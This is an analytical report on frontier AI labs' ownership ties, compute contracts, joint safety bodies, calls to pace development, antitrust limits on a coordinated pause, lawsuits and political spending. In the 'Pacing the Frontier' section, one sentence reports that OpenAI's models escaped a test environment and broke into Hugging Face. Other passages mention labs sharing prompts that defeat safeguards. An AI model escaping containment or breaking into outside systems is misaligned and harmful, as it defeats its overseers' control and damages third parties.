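A full merger would add 2 × 25.8 × 19.4 ≈ 1,000 points, about 15 times as much as Google's stake in Anthropic adds. The product is doubled because each lab would then take full account of the other's sales, while Anthropic owns none of Google today. The stake adds less than the 100 points at which American regulators presume a merger illegal, and Google would need to own about 20% of Anthropic to reach that threshold. If the market were defined as all operational AI compute, the stake would add only about 10 points.

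If Google takes a customer worth $100 in profit from Anthropic, its Anthropic shares lose $13.40 in value. Google still comes out $86.60 ahead, so it has reason to compete for the customer.

Google's lack of voting rights matters a lot here. If Google kept the same 13.4% stake but had full control of Anthropic, it would receive 13.4 cents of every dollar Anthropic earned and all of every dollar Gemini earned, so it would hold Claude back to help Gemini. The formula would then add about 3,800 points, far more than a merger would. Other shareholders could sue long before that happened, but the difference shows why a regulator would ask about control before the size of the stake.

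Amazon's and Nvidia's holdings in both OpenAI and Anthropic add nothing in this calculation. An investor that owns part of two rivals would prefer them not to undercut each other, but it can't act on that preference without influence over either. Amazon has its own models, so its stakes would have an effect if the calculation included more labs, but only a slight one because of its small market share.

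Studies disagree on how well such formulas predict prices. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) found that American air fares were 3 to 7% higher because the same investment funds owned shares in competing airlines. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the data and concluded that the pattern came from the airlines' market shares rather than from who owned them. Unlike Google at Anthropic, the funds in those studies also had voting rights.

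The larger problem is that the formula treats Google only as a competitor that owns shares, when Google also supplies Anthropic and sells its products. Google may learn Anthropic's prices and its plans for new capacity. It could give its own researchers the newest chips first, or demand tougher terms when a contract comes up for renewal. It needs no shareholder vote to do any of this, and a 1% shareholder with a large enough supply contract could do the same.

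Supply contracts can also soften competition, because Google earns more when demand for Claude pushes Anthropic's TPU spending above the contract's minimum. Below that minimum, Anthropic owes Google the same amount even if it wins more customers, so the contract gives Google an interest in Anthropic staying in business but not much interest in Claude beating Gemini.

### Whether the labs can do without Big Tech

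In *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech* (2023), Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argued that AI start-ups depend on Microsoft, Amazon or Google to train their systems and then to reach customers. As long as progress comes from ever larger models, they wrote, "there is no AI without Big Tech". On this view, the number of developers is a poor measure of competition, because new labs depend on the same few companies.

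The prospectus supports much of this. Anthropic has surpassed OpenAI in revenue and at times led the field on capability, but it still gets close to half its revenue through the three big cloud providers. Losing Anthropic's contract would barely reduce any of the three companies' sales, whereas Anthropic could not quickly replace the capacity. Its minimum yearly commitment to Google is about $16.5 billion, or 4% of Alphabet's revenue, and Cape Fear Advisors put the equivalent figures at 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon.

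But the thesis was easier to defend in 2023, when OpenAI depended on a single cloud. OpenAI has since added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and says in its prospectus that it manages them as "a single, fungible pool". *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) lists Anthropic as a cloud customer of all three companies. If Anthropic can move work between them, a supplier that raises its price or holds back chips risks losing the business to a direct competitor.

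Contract minimums with Amazon, Google and Microsoft make up about 31% of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in commitments. This share understates their importance, because another $161.2 billion is for equipment leased from Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. Anthropic has also had to turn to companies that were not central to AI a few years ago. Akamai, best known for speeding up websites, has a contract worth about $11.6 billion over seven years. Nscale, a young data-centre company, has promised Anthropic capacity with a yearly value about 23 times Nscale's revenue.

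Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also intends to set up its own data centres. It could then rent from fewer companies, but it would still depend on chip makers, nearly all of which rely on TSMC. Buying from several cloud providers protects a developer against a bad deal from any one of them, but it would help much less in a general shortage. Every provider with its own AI lab would then have the same reason to serve that lab first, even without coordinating with the others.

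## Agreements, joint bodies and shared appeals

Most of the shareholdings and supply contracts tie one developer to one backer. Joint bodies are closer to the consortium idea because they bring direct rivals together. The leading developers have founded several since 2016 and have made common promises to governments. Nearly all of these joint efforts concern safety practices, technical standards or security. In 2026, however, the heads of the main American labs also began to call for the whole industry to slow down, and an agreement to do so would limit output, as a cartel does.

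| Case | Companies involved | What they agreed to do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft, later many others | Discuss and publish good practice | Voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Amazon and Meta from 2024 | Support safety research and, from 2025, warn one another of threats | Signed agreement on sharing information |
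| White House commitments (2023) | Seven companies at first, 15 by September | Test models, protect them from theft, label AI output | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first, including xAI and Zhipu | Publish risk thresholds and safety plans | Voluntary |
| Agentic AI Foundation (2025) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Block, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others | Maintain shared software standards | Membership rules and open-source licences |
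| Project Glasswing (2026) | Anthropic, with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others | Use a restricted model to find and fix software flaws | Anthropic's terms of access |
| White House Accord (2026) | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Voluntary |

### Standing bodies

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit founded by companies, which universities, charities and news organisations soon joined. It has published guidance on topics such as labelling AI-generated images, but members don't have to follow it. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had found no evidence that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes. With so many members from outside the industry, the partnership would also be an unlikely place to plan a joint AGI project.

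The Frontier Model Forum, which admits only companies that build frontier models, launched in July 2023. Five days earlier, its four founders and three other companies had promised the White House that they would set up or join a body for developing shared safety standards. Romero read the launch as an admission that the four had always been together, but the promise is a more ordinary explanation.

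In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to misuse them, and capabilities that could endanger the public. If one developer finds a prompt that gets past its model's safeguards, it can warn the others before attackers try it on their models. This helps a rival protect its model without helping it build a stronger one. Warnings about capabilities are a partial exception, since they also reveal the sender's progress to competitors. Outsiders can't judge how much the members share, because the warnings are confidential.

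The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025, manages software that AI agents use. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and data. OpenAI contributed a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an open-source agent. OpenAI and Google had already adopted Anthropic's protocol, so the main change was that Anthropic no longer controlled it alone. Common standards make it easier for a customer to replace one lab's model with another's, which tends to increase competition. However, large members may steer the standards to suit themselves.

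### Promises to governments

Under the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to have their models tested before release, to guard the trained parameters and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 signatories on what they had disclosed. The average score was a little over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The scores may understate compliance, because a company could have kept a promise without publishing the evidence.

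The commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 went further. Each signatory promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The commitments led Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to publish safety frameworks by the February 2025 deadline, but did little to stop companies from rewriting their frameworks later. Anthropic, for example, has loosened its safety commitments under pressure from competitors.

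President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on each model during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties, and its four layers cover how a company supervises its models, not how fast it improves them. Musk's signature still matters because xAI had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum at its founding and in its first expansion.

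### Security against outsiders

Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found and exploited security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among them, although all three sell competing models.

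Those companies could use Mythos, but Anthropic did not give them the model's parameters or training methods. Anthropic alone decided to hold the model back and chose whom to admit, so the project looks more like a supplier choosing its customers than rivals pooling their research. It reduced a risk that the companies all shared, since they run much of the software that an attacker would target.

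The labs have a more commercial reason to cooperate against distillation, because training on a stronger model's outputs may be much cheaper than finding the same methods independently. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. Sharing information helps because someone who spreads requests across three labs may look like an ordinary customer to each.

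Cooperation against copying protects the leaders' market position more directly than any of their other joint work, since copying helps cheaper followers catch up. But each lab would have reason to block copying even if it acted alone, and the reported cooperation concerned detection rather than prices or releases. The wider industry has no single policy on open models. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic was not among the signatories of an open letter in the summer of 2026 and published its own position on open-weight models three days later. In it, Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

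### Pacing the Frontier

The largest joint appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from the labs' staff. The statement, published on 28 July, had more than 1,200 signatures within about a day and 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

They warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Society might need more time, they wrote, but each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development once AI systems do much of the work. One such tool might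 be a reliable way to check that a rival had stopped a training run.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time. They proposed no pause, speed limit or date, and left open what should trigger a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many signatories "don't want a pause" but were worried about how the technology was advancing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

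Support varied between the firms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count from the evening of publication, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Many Meta employees also signed, but SpaceX's xAI division was absent. Most employees had not signed on the first day, so the count doesn't show a consensus among staff. The concentration of senior staff among the signatories is more significant, because they help decide what the labs build.

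The companies were also involved in the employee statement. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. OpenAI then said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work on tools for doing so. Anthropic said it supported the statement and pointed to its own research on AI that helps build its successors.

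So at least one lab helped write a text that senior people at its rivals then signed. This coordination is closer to the consortium idea than a technical standard is. But the firms were coordinating a request to government, which makes sense only if they couldn't already set a common pace. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented on the statement that he would like labs to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

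Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, objected instead that the statement was "softpedaling" because it spoke of "emerging risks" when many experts fear human extinction. Mowshowitz conceded that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many people to sign. The signatures are therefore good evidence that the signatories support having the option to slow down, but weaker evidence that they agree on when to use it.

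Employees can also cooperate across firms while their employers compete. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes an appeal for limits on military AI. The signatories wrote that the government's pressure worked only if "none of us know where the others stand". Meanwhile, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept a military arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

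### From an appeal to a plan

In September, the companies' leaders moved from wanting the option to slow down to calling for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, regardless of what the other labs did. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training, and that some forms of coordination between firms would need government support because they were "legally challenging".

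Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, and Altman and Hassabis endorsed the direction the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, contrasted the four endorsements with years of feuds between the labs, but cautioned that they had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season ploy.

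The first step has had results. Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic has begun working with its evaluators, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. This practice can spread without a pact because each company can adopt it alone at modest cost.

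Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models between September and November. This is consistent with Amodei's proposal, which allows training to continue, and the releases might have come even sooner without the new caution. But there is no published limit on progress that the firms have agreed to observe, so outsiders have nothing to check their conduct against. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic says that pacing has to cover the whole industry, which lets investors expect the company to keep up with its rivals until they slow down too.

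Competition from China limits what an agreement among American labs could achieve. Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Epoch AI's average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models gives a rough idea of how much American labs could slow down. They might be able to slow somewhat more if Chinese labs depend on copying American models, because a slowdown would give those labs less to copy.

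### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had made a more drastic promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Like pacing, the promise was meant to prevent a late race in which nobody had time for safety. But pacing would keep several developers working at a lower speed, whereas under the Charter one developer would give way to another, concentrating the work in a single project.

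OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in 2025, and the text has no end date. But the clause seems to have little influence on what OpenAI does. OpenAI decides which projects are value-aligned and close enough to AGI, it promised to settle the details case by case, and a rival would struggle to enforce any of it. When Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-conscious lab, took the lead in capability in June 2026, OpenAI responded with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could reasonably say that Anthropic had not met the Charter's conditions, but the clause is so loose that OpenAI could say the same of almost any competitor. If it did decide to stand aside, it would also have to explain that decision to Microsoft, Amazon and its other investors.

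### Where competition law draws the line

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, including most deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that courts could treat a joint pause this way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

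Sharing safety information is usually much less risky. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, since technical details of an attack differ from prices or business plans. By the same reasoning, one lab can probably tell another which prompts defeat its safeguards. If the first lab also said it would release nothing before March, the other could safely wait too, and the exchange would begin to affect competition. A warning that a new model has dangerous biological capabilities is harder to classify, because it also reveals a competitor's progress.

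Slowing down can also take several legal forms. Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models:

- If each lab decides for itself, under public pressure, the legal risk is low because the labs have not agreed on anything.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct pact. One lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product, though.
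- If the labs sign a pausing agreement with one another, they risk a court condemning it outright as a limit on output.

A pause needs firm commitments, notification, checks and penalties to work, but these features would also prove an agreement in court. It is also unclear whether courts would accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might take a different view of a risk to the whole public, but a company that tried this defence could face years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

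*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined proposed forms of cooperation between AI developers under European Union law, including the promise in OpenAI's Charter to assist a leading project. EU law allows some agreements that restrict competition if they improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave real competition in place. A shared safety test could plausibly meet those conditions. OpenAI's promise would be much harder to justify under them, since OpenAI would stop competing altogether.

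American companies have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies opened a public inquiry into the subject in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told them that collaboration in AI could help competition, and that they should judge it by whether it made limiting output, coordinating prices, excluding others or suppressing innovation easier. An article in Lawfare proposed legal safe harbours for responsible cooperation, along with updated guidance that the agencies would assess good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

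Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building defences against newcomers, which a slowdown could do if it preserved the leaders' advantage. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and observes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race.

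Almost all the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption from Congress. Most thought existing law would be enough if the agencies explained how they would apply it, for instance by responding to plans that companies submit for review. One noted a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Their opposition carries some weight because the Chamber is a business lobby. Altman has also said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before addressing safety.

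In a lawsuit reported on 21 September, customers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Under *Twombly*, the suit will need facts that suggest an agreement, and four executives publicly praising the same essay may not be enough. Private messages about release dates, or a finished model that one lab held back on another's assurance, would be much stronger evidence. The companies' request for an exemption is some evidence against a secret pact, since firms already limiting output together would be taking a risk by drawing the antitrust agencies' attention to coordination. The request also shows that at least some of them want permission to coordinate on the pace of development.

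Congress could remove much of the legal problem without granting an exemption. Felstead points out that if a statute required every frontier developer to stop at a given capability threshold, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation with compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. Legislators would set the limits, but the companies that know most about the technology would play a large part in advising them.

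## Lawsuits, lobbying and recruitment battles

The companies that signed the joint safety pledges have also fought in court, bid huge sums for one another's researchers and taken opposite sides on new laws. These conflicts count against the consortium idea, but some are weaker evidence than they seem, because Musk or his companies brought the main lawsuits and the firms often ask the US government for the same things.

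### Musk against OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years as a non-profit. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business that made them rich. He also sued Microsoft, alleging that it had helped them. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that OpenAI was like a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

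OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations had no conditions attached and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026). They also pointed to the non-profit's remaining stake in the business, which Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* puts at roughly $200 billion. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, they called the suit a tactic to slow a rival, which Musk denied.

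On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to its donors. The limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury decided that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

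The evidence disclosed in the lawsuit is more useful here than the verdict because it shows that OpenAI's founders were fighting over who would control AGI years before they ran competing companies. In emails from 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they feared that the structure he wanted would give him personal control over AGI. Brockman wrote in his private notes that claiming to be committed to the non-profit would be a lie if OpenAI became a for-profit company three months later.

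However, Sutskever testified that in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board fired Altman, the board discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever opposed it, and the talks soon failed. The merger would have put two of today's leading developers under one management, which is much closer to a single AGI project than any of their joint bodies. But the board discussed it during a crisis, and both companies have since grown as rivals.

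Musk also looked for allies against OpenAI among its competitors. In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. According to a later court filing by OpenAI, he had discussed financing the bid with Zuckerberg, although Meta did not join it. Meta had already asked California's attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company.

### The suits by Musk's companies

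xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring its engineers, among them Xuechen Li. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that Lin did not let it try again. The ruling doesn't establish that no secrets moved with the engineers. An employer isn't liable just because a new employee knows things.

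Musk's companies also sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that Apple had shut out other chatbots by building ChatGPT into the iPhone. Apple settled, and the judge refused to let OpenAI see the terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026).

Musk's side filed all these suits, so they are better evidence of one founder's hostility to OpenAI than of how Google, Anthropic and Microsoft treat one another. Companies that depend on each other for compute or sales also have good reason to settle disputes in private.

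### Bidding for researchers

The firms also compete for staff. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new superintelligence lab. Meta then recruited from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers that large. The New York Times reported that Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years.

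After several departures, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". OpenAI reviewed its pay and later gave many researchers large bonuses. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to individual employees, saying that it would be unfair to the others. Despite Meta's offers, at least two researchers left its new lab for OpenAI within weeks of joining.

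These bids, like the frequent moves between labs, are evidence against a secret agreement on hiring or pay. They also suggest how much a few people's knowledge is worth to a lab that has plenty of chips but trails the leaders, as Meta did.

Some of the largest payments went to start-ups. In these deals, a big company pays to license the start-up's technology and hires its founders and best researchers. The start-up passes much of the money to its investors and carries on with its remaining staff. Because the buyer doesn't acquire the company, it can often close the deal without waiting for a long merger review.

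| Date | Buyer | Start-up | Reported price | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft | Inflection AI | $650m | Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff |
| August 2024 | Google | Character.AI | $2.7bn | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and some researchers |
| July 2025 | Google | Windsurf | $2.4bn | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and some researchers |
| December 2025 | Nvidia | Groq | $20bn | Jonathan Ross and other leaders |

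Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, which makes coding software, for about $3 billion. When news of the plan got out, Anthropic cut back Windsurf's access to Claude, and Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase then fell through, reportedly in part because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would have given it rights to Windsurf's technology, and Google hired the founders within hours. Fierce competition among large companies can therefore add to concentration, as it did here by leaving the market with one fewer independent firm under its original leaders.

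### Positions on four policies

The firms' rivalry extends to legislation. The most divisive issue has been federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. California then passed SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties.

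The table relies on the firms' own statements, mostly from 2025. Google and Meta left some of the argument to trade groups.

| Firm | Federal pre-emption | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Called the ten-year ban too blunt | Endorsed it before it passed | Welcomed the final version; a co-founder had criticised a draft | Wants tighter controls |
| OpenAI | Asked for it in March 2025; later called for binding national rules | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Supported the final version but preferred a federal law | Keep controls on China, sell more to allies |
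| Google | Asked for it in March 2025 | Its trade groups opposed it | Its trade groups opposed it | Wants "balanced" controls that burden cloud companies less |
| Meta | Objects to a "patchwork" of state rules | Called the signed law a positive step | An alliance it co-founded opposed it | No public position on the main 2025 bill |
| Nvidia | Wants a single federal standard | Not aimed at chip makers | Not aimed at chip makers | Opposes most controls |

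Financial ties have not brought the companies' policy positions into line. Google, which owns part of Anthropic, asked for federal pre-emption of state AI laws in the same year that Amodei campaigned against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Two months after Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

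Anthropic (2026) still supports tighter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. It also says transparency is no longer enough and that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. It wants mandatory national rules that depend on a model's capability and risk, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 in *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*. The two companies now disagree less about whether to regulate frontier AI than about what happens to state laws in the meantime.

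### What a firm asks for and what it wants

Lobbying filings are less informative than these statements. American companies must disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take. Nvidia and Anthropic could list the same export bill in their filings while lobbying for opposite outcomes.

Public positions can mislead too. A company may ask for more than it expects to get, or endorse a bill it can no longer stop. OpenAI and Meta both praised state safety laws at or after signing, too late to affect whether they passed. A company may also support a rule because it would hurt a competitor more. SB 53 required safety plans of a kind that Anthropic already published, so Anthropic had to change little to comply.

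The GAIN AI Act of 2025 is a good example of mixed motives. It would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Supporters described it as a matter of national security. Microsoft backed it, and Amazon reportedly did so in private. Both companies may sincerely worry about China, but their support doesn't prove it, because they buy large numbers of Nvidia chips and would have gained priority over Chinese customers. Nvidia opposed the bill, which would have limited its freedom to choose its buyers.

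A position is better evidence of conviction when it costs the company money. Anthropic's support for export controls meets that standard only in part, because it could annoy an important supplier, but the controls would also hold back Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Claude.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation in the midterms. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light rules and a national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture-capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million. They had promised $50 million, but Brockman dropped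 the second half partly because OpenAI's staff revolted, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). OpenAI says the couple's donation was personal.

On the other side is Public First Action, a non-profit tied to several super PACs that favour stronger safeguards. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given it $40 million on condition that none of the money is used to influence elections. Some early coverage missed this condition, including Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. Still, a donation for policy campaigns can free other donors' money for candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

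Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was openly funding candidates, but senior people at both companies were. Not everyone at OpenAI backed Brockman. Curi's count of $48 million from safety groups and individual donors includes gifts from at least one OpenAI researcher.

Meta set up its own political committees, focused mainly on state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company had committed $65 million. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous online tracker, had found only $1.9 million of spending by Meta's committees by 22 June. The figures aren't directly comparable, because committees can hold money for months before spending it and state filings are harder to collect than federal ones.

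AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to figures Stan takes from the writer Molly White's tracker. More than a quarter went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

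Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a rejection of regulation. According to Fortune (2026), their race was the only one of the first 35 elections with AI money in which the two camps opposed each other. Elsewhere they mostly supported candidates in different places, so they seem to have competed less directly than one would infer from the totals.

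Both networks did well in the other primaries. A report republished by Rep. Lieu's office found that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won and one had lost, while the other two had not yet faced a vote. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. But a committee can raise its success rate by supporting people who were going to win anyway. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

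Leading the Future's largest bet on such a race was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews. Stan reports that committees linked to the group spent $4.8 million on Graham. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI money in that race at nearly $4.1 million.

White also found that candidates backed by AI or cryptocurrency money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. This result reflects crypto spending more than AI spending, because one crypto campaign in Ohio accounted for over $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side. Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans in Colorado, who lost, but a Republican it had helped win a primary in Alabama also lost.

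These results are a poor test of whether the money worked, because Democrats won nationally by a wide margin and many Republicans supported by either camp lost as a result. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI didn't decide most people's votes for Congress. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) quotes a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more named corruption and the cost of living. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

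### Where interests coincide and where they part

The firms agree most when they want something from outside the industry. They all need electricity, and they want more chips and data centres. In 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to plan for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and OpenAI called for the United States to add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year. OpenAI also asked the government to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres, which would help its competitors too.

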